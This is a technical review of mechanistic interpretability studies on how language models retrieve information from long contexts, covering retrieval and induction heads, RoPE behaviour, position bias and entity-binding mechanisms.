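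Mistral, however, failed one of the controls. Zeroing the same dimensions in supposedly unrelated heads lowered its accuracy to 0.00, a larger drop than zeroing them in the retrieval heads caused. Bayram's main detector checks only whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle at the position where the answer begins. With heads selected by a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle, altering the detected heads lowered accuracy to zero and altering the control heads left it at 1.00. The first detector had probably missed important heads, some of which then served as controls. Another run with the first detector and similar settings gave a control accuracy of 0.585 instead of 0.00, so the sizes of these effects are unreliable, but their direction is much better supported.

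Bayram also tested whether a higher base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2, both with a base of 500,000, had 47 and 87, and Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of 1 million, had 59. A higher base did not appear to prevent the heads from forming, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

### An unexplained jump in head counts

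Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 saved versions of OLMo-2 from its main training stage. The count stayed near 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then jumped to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly. But the finished model has only 81 to 95, depending on the run, and Bayram does not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the finished model went through a further training stage, which may have reduced the count. Another is that Bayram measured the saved versions differently. Counts depend on the input lengths and the threshold, which the paper lists for the finished model but not for the saved versions. The count fell to 112 once during the plateau and then recovered, which suggests that many heads were close to the threshold or that the measurement was unstable.

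The earliest saved version, after 84 billion tokens, already had about as many retrieval heads as the finished model, so the data do not show that the heads the finished model uses appeared suddenly. Running one detector with identical settings on the last saved version and the finished model would test both explanations.

### Why the ends of an input have an advantage

Some models use information in the middle of an input less well than information at either end. Dilution and rotation do not by themselves explain this U-shaped pattern. The proposed causes are architecture, position encoding and training.

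The architectural theory begins with the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. The first token then enters the average at every position, while the last enters only its own. A second layer averages these averages and adds to the first token's advantage. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the influence on the final position of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the input and 1 the end, after $H$ such layers:

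$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With two layers, the first tenth of the input has 33 percent of the total influence and the last tenth has 0.5 percent. Residual connections, which pass each position's vector on unchanged, add a strong influence from the final token. With both effects, a plot of influence against position is a lopsided U.

Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change to each input token affected the final position in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence was U-shaped even before training. The curve was almost identical with and without RoPE, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. A trained version of the model had the same broad U shape, but with added spikes at document boundaries.

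This is good evidence for an architectural bias, but it does not fully explain the accuracy curve. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the question comes after the passages, so the final token is not part of any passage. A spike in influence at that token cannot explain why models use the last passage well unless training spreads the advantage to earlier tokens, as Chowdhury suggests. Chowdhury also says that influence measured this way is not retrieval accuracy.

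Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that without residual connections, influence collapses onto the first token as layers accumulate. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added position encoding to this theory. It showed that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens, as do position encodings that favour nearby keys. One such encoding is ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance.

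Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with measured influence in ten trained models. The average error was 9 percent of the input's length, compared with 62 percent for the theory without residual connections. When they changed the strength of attention relative to the residual connections in six models, influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. The predictions depend on training as well as architecture, because they use the balance between attention and residual connections measured in each trained model. Most of the tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work.

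To test the role of training, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list were nearly perfect at every position, though they tended to start from the beginning. Models trained to recall only the last few words favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model stayed almost perfect but began its recall from either end.

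The preference for early words still depended on the model's architecture. It also appeared in a recurrent network, which reads from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. Disrupting the attention sinks in the GPT-2 and Llama models removed this preference and impaired recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few words.

The models trained only on whole-list recall have the same causal mask and residual connections as the others, yet their recall does not drop in the middle of the list. An architectural bias therefore does not make this drop inevitable, at least on short lists. This fits the variation between models, input lengths and tasks in behavioural tests, which *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) also notes. None of these theories identifies the heads responsible.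 A separate account attributes part of the curve to how models match names to facts.

### Different tasks and heads need different speeds

Wu, Du and Peng describe two ways RoPE can fail on long inputs. In semantic reversal, a change of distance alone makes a head give the wrong token a higher score. Suppose that for the query "country", the slow dimensions contribute 4 to the score of "France" and 3 to that of "chair". At one distance, the fast dimensions add 1 to "France" and nothing to "chair", so "France" scores 5 and "chair" scores 3. At another, they add −1 and 0.5, so "France" scores 3 and "chair" scores 3.5. In positional insensitivity, moving a token by one position changes its score too little for the head to distinguish neighbouring positions.

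Strengthening the fast dimensions reduces the second problem but makes the first more likely. Wu, Du and Peng proved that, under certain conditions, a given difference between two scores must run into at least one of these problems beyond some input length. The proof covers single comparisons within one head, so it does not set a maximum context length for a whole model, which can divide the work among its heads.

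They also built a diagnostic tool that takes queries and keys from a normal run and calculates how their scores would change at other distances. They applied it to 49 task settings in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning tasks ranked as relatively more prone to semantic reversal, and tasks with several similar keys as more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66 but differed sharply on tasks that ask for the item next to a given one.

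Wu, Du and Peng weakened, froze or strengthened the fast dimensions according to this diagnosis. Accuracy improved in just under two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the researchers tried several adjustments for each setting and reported the best result on the same examples, so some gains would be likely by chance.

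In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that heads within one model also need to be treated differently from one another. They trained a single head to decide whether a needle was inside a given window of positions. With wider windows, the head used dimensions that rotate more slowly, and it barely used many of the others. Letting the head learn its own rotation speeds improved accuracy.

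They also measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to, using a formula that in its simplest form is $1/\sum_i A_i^2$. It gives 1 if a single token gets all the attention, and $L$ if $L$ tokens share it equally. In Llama-3-8B, the value for one head in the first layer grew roughly in proportion to input length, reaching a few hundred. For a head in layer 29, it stayed between 1 and 2 at every length tested. The layer-29 head evidently avoids dilution, but its one or two tokens could include the attention sink, so a low value does not prove that the head retrieves anything.

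A retrieval head has to keep this number low as the input grows, which requires larger differences between scores, while a head that summarises the whole input needs the number to rise. Some models counter dilution by multiplying all scores by the same length-dependent factor, which suits retrieval heads better than summarising ones. AdaRoPE instead lets each head learn its own rotation speeds and its own scaling with length. It gave better average results than standard RoPE in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and extended an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to longer inputs more successfully than YaRN, a common method that treats all heads alike.

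In the models trained from scratch, the learned scaling was mild after the first layer, multiplying scores by only about 1.12 on average when the input is eight times the reference length. A gap of 10 would widen to about 11.2, but it would need to reach 12.1 to keep the needle's weight unchanged against eight times as many equal competitors. However, the scaling is averaged over all the heads in a layer, so individual retrieval heads may have learned much stronger scaling.

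## The same heads compared on short and long inputs

If long inputs engaged different heads, as in version (a), the heads that matter on a short prompt should matter less as the text grows. Comparisons between models are evidence against this, since Liang and colleagues and Tokui and colleagues both found most retrieval heads in place before long-context training. Other groups have followed heads within a single model, over parts of the range from two sentences to 100,000 tokens. They mostly found the same heads in use at all the lengths they tested, though these heads put less of their attention on the right passage as the text grew. The clearest changes they observed depended more on the question than on the length of the text.

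### Finding long-range heads without a long document

In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) located the heads that need distant text by using a sequence of about 2,500 random tokens, repeated four times. They computed two scores for every head. The induction score is the attention a head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The echo score is the attention it gives to the earlier copy itself. If the text contains "B C" and the model later reaches another "B", an induction head attends to "C" and an echo head attends to the first "B". Echo heads behave like the duplicate-token heads of the indirect-object circuit, which attended from the second "John" to the first.

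Tang and colleagues gave the whole input only to the 14 percent of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1 percent with the highest echo scores. In Llama-2-7B-80K, that would be about 143 and 10 of the 1,024 heads. The other heads kept the first four tokens, a recent stretch of at least 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the input, and an average of everything dropped. The needle-test score of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rose with the share of induction heads that kept full access:

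| Heads with full access | Needle score (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.5 |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.4 |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.6 |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.6 |
| All | 87.1 |

In a question-answering test, the unprotected heads could attend only to the latest 4,000 tokens. The model scored 46.9 percent with every head protected, 45.5 percent with the detected heads protected, and 40.7 percent with random heads protected, no better than with none protected.

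A head's behaviour on repeated noise therefore predicts whether a model needs it to find a sentence in a long document. This is evidence that short-prompt circuits carry over to long contexts, because researchers worked out induction on small models and short texts. But the probe is 10,000 tokens long, with 2,500 tokens between copies, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether a shorter one selects the same heads. Their explanation of the echo heads is also doubtful. Adding the 1 percent improved retrieval considerably, which they suggest is because induction heads depend on echo heads. In the "Dursley" example, however, the induction head depends on a previous-token head, which attends to a different position from an echo head.

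Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, identified long-range heads from the model's weights alone. A head's QK half compares two positions through the product of its key and query matrices, $W_K^\top W_Q$. The singular values of this product give the strengths of the separate kinds of match the head can make. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in their sum, then

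$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while values with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In heads with a low effective rank, a few kinds of match dominate. Yang and colleagues classify these as retrieval heads and the rest as local heads.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by hiding a passkey in 32,000 tokens and restricting more and more heads to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank and hardly changed when they started with the highest. On LongBench, a set of 21 long-document tasks, the model scored 48.7 with all heads intact. When only half the heads kept full access, it scored 47.6 if those were the lowest-rank heads in each layer, 30.9 if they were chosen at random, and 23.3 if they were the highest-rank heads.

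The weights are the same at every input length, so this success means that much of a head's role is fixed before the model receives any text. Including RoPE's rotations in the calculation barely changed the ranking, with correlations above 0.98 at distances up to 128,000 tokens. But the classification is coarse. It selects half the heads, far more than the 3 to 6 percent that Wu and colleagues counted as retrieval heads, so different heads within that half could still perform retrieval at different lengths.

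Yang and colleagues also mapped how far back each head of Qwen2.5-7B attends on average, for inputs of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. Judging from heatmaps, they found that the pattern across layers and heads stayed largely the same. Average distance is an imperfect guide to retrieval, because a head that attends mostly to the attention sink also has a large average distance unless the calculation excludes the sink. Even the shortest of these inputs is much longer than the prompts used in circuit studies, but one illustration uses a short prompt. Given "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange.", a head in layer 15 with low effective rank attends to the relevant words. A single chosen example is weak evidence, but it matches what version (d) predicts for a short prompt that requires retrieval.

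### The same heads as the filler grows

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, came closer to the clean design by testing one task at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They studied guardrails, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and hid an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text. The average share of unsafe inputs detected fell from 76 percent at the shortest length to 25 percent at the longest. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the input instead, detection fell only from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the loss came from the harmless text around the passage.

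In six of the guardrails, they ranked every head at each length by its attention per token to the unsafe passage relative to the filler. A small group of heads in the middle and later layers ranked highly across lengths. As the inputs got longer, the whole model's attention from the final position to the passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. This is version (c), in which the same heads attend to the passage more weakly.

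An intervention partly supports this reading. Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads slightly lowered it. Hiding all the filler raised detection by 22.5 points, more than three times the largest gain from strengthening the selected heads, so other heads may also matter. Chen and colleagues also selected the heads by their average rank over the eight lengths, which does not show whether the top heads at 256 words are the same as those at 32,768.

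Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, started with a short prompt containing one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and a question asking for the code. In each of five models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the statement in this prompt, then tracked them as filler lengthened the input. With random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. With filler statements in the same format as the original, it answered only 11 to 21 percent correctly at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

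On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, these eight heads' attention to the original statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the right answer's probability fell, while input length explained 2 to 8 percent. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variation in the two models Liu tested over that range. So heads chosen on a two-sentence prompt are still informative at 32,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a different set of heads taking over on longer inputs.

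However, Liu did not alter the heads, so their attention may vary along with that of the heads that affect the answer. The failures were also unusual, because they occurred mostly when a filler statement gave the river a second code. Nothing in the prompt indicates which code is right, so a model that finds both statements can only guess. Without such a contradiction, losses were small and attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of them.

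Liu's results also weaken one argument that length alone harms performance. Du and colleagues masked the filler so that no head could attend to it, and accuracy still fell. Liu found that masking lowered retrieval accuracy to about 50 percent at 32,000 tokens, but the same filler barely lowered accuracy when the model could attend to it. Masking creates a gap in positions that is unusual for the model and seems to be harmful in itself. Liu also reproduced the loss on exam questions, but did not test visible filler on those questions beyond 4,000 tokens, so length may still impair reasoning.

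### Restoring the lost attention

Using the 20-passage task from *Lost in the Middle*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tested whether errors follow the loss of attention and whether restoring it corrects them, as version (c) predicts. They ranked the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B by attention to the relevant passage while the model wrote its answer, then compared the top five with and without the 19 distracting passages:

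| Layer and head | Relevant passage, alone | With 19 others, right answer | With 19 others, wrong answer | Sink, alone | Sink, with 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 23 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 12, 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 15, 18 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 15, 22 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 14, 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

All five heads attend strongly to the relevant passage when it stands alone, so they are not specific to long inputs. With distractors present, they attend less to the sink and more to the documents overall, but the relevant passage gets a smaller share, and by far the smallest when the answer is wrong. These wrong answers are all to questions the model answered correctly when given only the relevant passage.

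Zhu and colleagues then increased the top 20 heads' attention to the relevant passage, and accuracy rose from 59 to 91.6 percent. Doing the same for a similar number of random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percent. Reducing the top 20 heads' attention to the passage lowered accuracy to 32 percent, close to the 27.6 percent the model achieved without the passage.

This is the best causal evidence for version (c) among these comparisons, although the intervention increased attention to the passage by more than the distractors had reduced it. It replaced a head's total attention $\pi$ to the passage with $\pi^{0.1}$, which turns 0.2 into 0.85, well above what any of the five heads gives the passage when it appears alone. Accuracy also exceeded the 84.7 percent that the model reached with only the relevant passage. With a milder exponent of 0.3, which turns 0.2 into 0.62, accuracy still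 improved, so the conclusion does not depend on the extreme setting.

The experimenters had to specify which passage was relevant. Without that information, adding trained vectors to the heads' queries and keys raised accuracy only to 67.1 percent, mostly by moving attention away from the attention sink. Because Zhu and colleagues ranked the heads with all 20 passages present, at about 3,000 tokens, their list could be missing heads that matter only when the relevant passage is the only one in the prompt.

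### Heads that switch with the question

A fixed list of heads also doesn't show how much their use varies from token to token. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025), a head counts as local at a given step if at least 60 percent of its attention falls on the first 16 tokens or the nearest 112. Some heads were local more than 95 percent of the time, others less than half the time, and many switched between local and non-local attention.

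Donhauser and colleagues restricted local heads to those 128 tokens and measured the effect on long-document tasks. They could treat up to 60 percent of heads as local without lowering performance when each head had one permanent label, and up to 90 percent when they chose the local heads again at every step. So predicting a single token may require distant text in only about a tenth of the heads, but those heads vary from token to token, and a permanent list has to include all of them.

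They also kept a long document from RULER and replaced its question with a request to describe language models in a few sentences. Outside the first layer, nearly all heads became local. This is the comparison needed for version (d), since the length stays the same and only the need for retrieval changes. A study that used only prompts that don't need retrieval would miss the long-range heads, even if those prompts were thousands of tokens long.

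The experiment supports only half of version (d). It cannot show that a 50-token prompt with a fact and a question engages the same heads as a long document, because the method defines every head as local on any prompt shorter than 128 tokens. The switching is also not evidence for version (a), because the heads change with the query even when the length is fixed.

### A census of one model's heads

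In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended on ordinary prose. The sample was 102,400 query positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60 percent of all attention went to sinks. Of the rest, just over half stayed within the nearest 64 tokens, 18 percent went to content words farther back, and 17 percent went to distant commas, articles and similar tokens that seemed to contribute nothing. Induction and copying targets received about 6 percent.

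Almost every head had a mixture of uses. Excluding attention sinks, the median head gave only 23 percent of its attention to its most common use. The name "retrieval head" therefore describes one of a head's uses, which may not be its main one on ordinary prose.

Oskin next looked for heads whose attention to distant tokens helps to predict the model's next token. Of the 16 heads selected on one half of the novels, 13 were also among the 16 selected on the other half, and all 13 were in layers 15 to 22. These "reader" heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. A rule that copies whatever followed that occurrence raised agreement with the model's predictions by about 1.6 points over a simple word-based forecaster. The best rule that chose the occurrence using only the text added less than 1 point.

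The reader heads partly perform induction over several tokens. Across all heads, a position that follows a one-token match with the current text received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance, and one that follows a two-token match received 3.8 times. In one reader head, these figures were 21 and 176 times. But the reader heads also select occurrences that matching tokens cannot explain. After "to pay the", they attended to an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene. In about four out of five cases where the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the occurrence they selected shared no preceding token with the current text.

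Oskin identifies these heads with the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues but ablated none of them. The census also used fairly short inputs, in which "far" means 65 or more tokens back. Oskin links the heads to long range only by layer. When the model found a needle far outside its nearest 8,000 tokens, attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15, which contains some of the reader heads. Oskin states that the study did not measure the overlap between individual heads in the two settings. Each layer has 32 heads, so the two settings could use entirely different heads in the same layer, and this part of the study cannot distinguish version (a) from the others.

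Further experiments separated two stages of retrieving distant text. Oskin controlled when a needle was visible to Mistral in 32,000-token documents with three similar needles. The model gave the right code in all 8 documents when the needle became visible at the key word in the question, but in only 2 to 4 of 8 when it became visible after that word. It failed every time when the needle was visible for the question but hidden again before the answer. The model evidently finds the passage while reading the question and copies from it while writing the answer. This fits the earlier suggestion that detectors disagree partly because they pick up heads from different steps.

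Distance alone did little harm to such reads. Oskin changed the stored positions of distant keys in 25 ways, including moving them all to one position, and Mistral still found a single needle in all 7,500 trials. Within the model's training range of 32,000 tokens, the only placement that failed was distance zero, the current token's own position. With the needle moved 100,000 tokens back, far outside that range, Mistral found it in only 21 percent of trials.

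### Shared words survive the distance, descriptions do not

Those needles shared a distinctive word with the question. Oskin also asked for them by description, as when a question mentions a pet and the passage a cat. Three similar needles served as decoys, and the prompt included one worked example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the needle's distance from the question, where the farthest distance is 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models:

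| Model | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Farthest | Farthest, shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1 | 71.6 | 63.0 | – | – | 7.4 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 60.5 | 44.4 | 28.4 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 97.5 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 93.9 |

Without the worked example, the two smaller models scored 11 and 16 percent at the farthest distance. So a method that succeeds about 90 percent of the time at 1,000 tokens succeeds between 0 and 16 percent of the time at long range, while retrieval by a shared word still works. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filler text also changed between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens, but accuracy had fallen steeply before that change.

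Of these results, this one comes closest to version (b). The models can find a passage near the question by matching its words or its meaning, but they can find a distant one only by matching its words. If the same heads do both kinds of matching, the mixture of mechanisms has changed. If other heads do the matching by meaning, then some heads that work on short inputs stop working on long ones, which is a form of version (a). Oskin did not trace the heads involved, so either is possible.

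Moving the passage closer did not fix the failure. With the passage just beyond the nearest 8,000 tokens and less competing text, Mistral found it in 24 of 25 documents when the question shared a word with it, but in only 1 of 25 when the question used a description instead. Asking the model to name the described thing first raised correct answers from 9 to 56 of 81 for Mistral and from 13 to 61 of 81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Once the model has written the word, it can find the passage by matching that word, which still works at a distance.

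Oskin concludes that reading distant text depends on matching exact words. This holds for these three models but probably not for all, because GPT-4o still answered most *NoLiMa* questions at 32,000 tokens without exact words to match.

### Are retrieval heads induction heads?

Wu and colleagues looked for retrieval heads by analogy with induction heads, expecting to find a mechanism that copies text under some condition. Bayram distinguishes the two by what triggers the copying, which is a repeated token for an induction head and a question for a retrieval head. These definitions describe behaviours, and one head can show both.

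Many of the same heads work on both short and long inputs. Tang and colleagues used an induction probe to find heads that models need for long documents, and Oskin's reader heads all attend more to longer matches. *HeadMem* compared induction and retrieval scores directly. In its Llama and Mistral models, the 16 detected retrieval heads as a group showed the induction pattern, and the two scores were correlated across all the heads of each model.

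Such a correlation can mislead, as Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* when they compared induction heads with function-vector heads. A function-vector head's output encodes a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples, such as giving a word's opposite. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, they scored heads for both types and took the top 2 percent on each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15 percent in the others. Yet the heads on one list typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

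Much of the apparent importance of induction heads for learning from examples came from heads that were also function-vector heads. Ablating induction heads impaired this learning. When Yin and Steinhardt spared any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than 1 billion parameters shrank to about that of ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm.

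The same could be true of retrieval. Tang and colleagues' 14 percent may contain a smaller group that the model needs for long documents for some other reason, along with many induction heads that contribute little. To find out, researchers would have to ablate induction heads with low retrieval scores and, separately, retrieval heads with low induction scores. A shared history might also explain the correlation. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads begin as induction heads and lose much of that behaviour as they became function-vector heads, so a high induction score can be left over from an earlier role.

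Studies also measure induction scores at different distances. Yin and Steinhardt repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens, while Tang and colleagues repeated one of about 2,500. A head that depends on the fast dimensions of RoPE might perform induction only at the shorter distance. Both tests use the same task and no natural language, so running them on one model would show whether the same heads perform induction at both distances.

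## Matching names to facts as the list grows

Under version (b), the same heads retrieve facts by a different mixture of mechanisms. To test this, researchers need inputs on which each mechanism would give a different answer, and they have built them from lists like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", a model has to keep track of which person goes with which food, an ability known as entity binding. Early studies used lists of two or three pairs and found that models retrieve by a pair's position in the list, but this explains only part of what models do on longer lists.

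### Tags and lookbacks in short lists

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They concluded that the model adds tags, which they named binding IDs, to its internal states. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches the person's.

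Swapping the tags of the two countries reduced accuracy from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03, as expected if the model now gives each person the other's country. Swapping the people's tags as well, so that the pairs matched again, restored accuracy to at least 0.97. Adding random vectors instead changed almost nothing.

The tags reflect the order of the pairs, not their exact location in the text. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the two people swapped locations, and the answers hardly changed. In this research, "retrieval by position" therefore means retrieval by a pair's place in the list, such as "the second pair".

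*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention can use such tags. In the stories it studies, two characters each fill a container with a drink. While reading the story, the model stores a tag (the address) at the drink's token, next to content it may need later (the payload). When it reaches the question, it builds a matching tag (the pointer) at the final token. The pointer acts as a query and the address as a key, so attention finds the drink's token and copies the payload to the final token. The model does this twice, first using the tags of the character and the container to retrieve the drink's own tag, which records the drink's place in the story, and then using that tag to retrieve the word for the drink.

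In one experiment with Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with different drinks and the characters in opposite orders. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, in the original story and "tea", the first drink mentioned, in the other. They copied the state of the final token from the second story's run into the original's. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the state evidently contained "the first drink" but not yet the word itself.

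### Three mechanisms, three answers

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and tested two other mechanisms alongside the positional one. One is a lexical mechanism, which uses a word from the question. When asked what Tim loves, the model locates the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves "tea".

This works only if the answer comes after that word in the list. Attention only reaches backwards, so in "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" cannot hold information about tea. For the question "Who loves tea?", Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore proposed a reflexive mechanism, in which the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the later token "tea" while reading the list. The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Tim".

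Their main experiment makes the three mechanisms disagree. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the final token's state from the second run into the first (an interchange intervention), at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The answer to the original prompt then depends on what the copied state contains:

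| Mechanism | Content of the copied state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | – | tea |

Since "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, the copied state might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the right answer in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the original list. Patching the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching the next layer did. The state at the usual layer must have contained a pointer, which has no effect if the word it points to is missing.

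Blocking attention confirmed that reflexive retrieval takes an extra step. Accuracy on questions that need the pointer fell to 6 percent when, in layers 8 to 12, the word in the question could attend to neither its earlier copy in the list nor the token after that copy. Accuracy on questions that suit the lexical mechanism was still 90 percent when that word could not attend to any list item at any layer. Tang and colleagues' echo heads also attend to earlier copies of the current word, so fetching such pointers may be one reason models need those heads for long documents.

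### What happens with 20 groups

With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when the copied state pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. The same pattern held for every list length from 3 to 20 groups, and position accounted for fewer of the middle answers as the list grew. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could identify the first and last groups, but the states for middle groups overlapped, increasingly so in longer lists.

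The figure of 20 percent understates the influence of position, because the positional signal in the middle of the list is still present but imprecise. Many answers that matched none of the three predictions were close to the place this signal predicted. For instance, if the copied state pointed to the tenth group, the model might choose an item from the ninth or the twelfth.

The other two mechanisms compensate for this blur, and how much each contributes depends on the question. Most tasks had groups of three, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the first member of a group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it asked for the last. The model used both for the middle member.

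Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, but ran all ten tasks on only two of them. The pattern was consistent in all these tests and persisted when they varied the wording from group to group.

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms favour the same item. The patch makes them favour different items, so these percentages show which mechanism prevails when they conflict, not how much the model relies on each one in normal use. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose prompts on which two of the mechanisms agreed, the model consistently gave the answer those two favoured.

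*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result with ten groups in Gemma-2-2B, although the two studies share an author. The positional account predicted the effect of patches well for the first three groups and the last, but not for the six in between. Yet the model answered more than 98 percent of the unpatched questions correctly, so it reliably retrieves items from the middle of the list by some means that the positional account leaves out. Researchers still use very short lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), for example, tests binding IDs on two pairs.

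A blurred order signal should matter most when only order identifies the right item, as with the identical requests in MRCR v2. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models which retrieve almost perfectly by content from million-token inputs still fail to retrieve items by position in short lists, especially when counting from the end. Both results are what we would expect if the blurred signal caused these failures, but neither shows that it does.

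### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula that gives a score $Y_i$ to the candidate answer in each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The lexical term raises only the score of $i_L$, and the reflexive term only that of $i_R$, each by a weight that depends on the group's place in the list. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$. Its width is $\sigma(i_P) = \alpha (i_P/n)^2 + \beta (i_P/n) + \gamma$, where $n$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. The fitted curve is narrow when $i_P$ is at the start of the list, widest when it is in the middle and narrower again towards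 the end.

A wider bell curve is also lower, so blurring weakens the positional signal as well as spreading it. Suppose, using invented weights, that the positional weight is 10 and the lexical mechanism adds 5 to a group far from $i_P$. With a width of 0.5, the positional term adds about 8.0 to the group at $i_P$, making that group about 20 times as probable as the lexical one. With a width of 4, it adds only 1.0, and the lexical group becomes about 55 times as probable as the one at $i_P$. The same two signals can therefore produce opposite answers at different places in the list.

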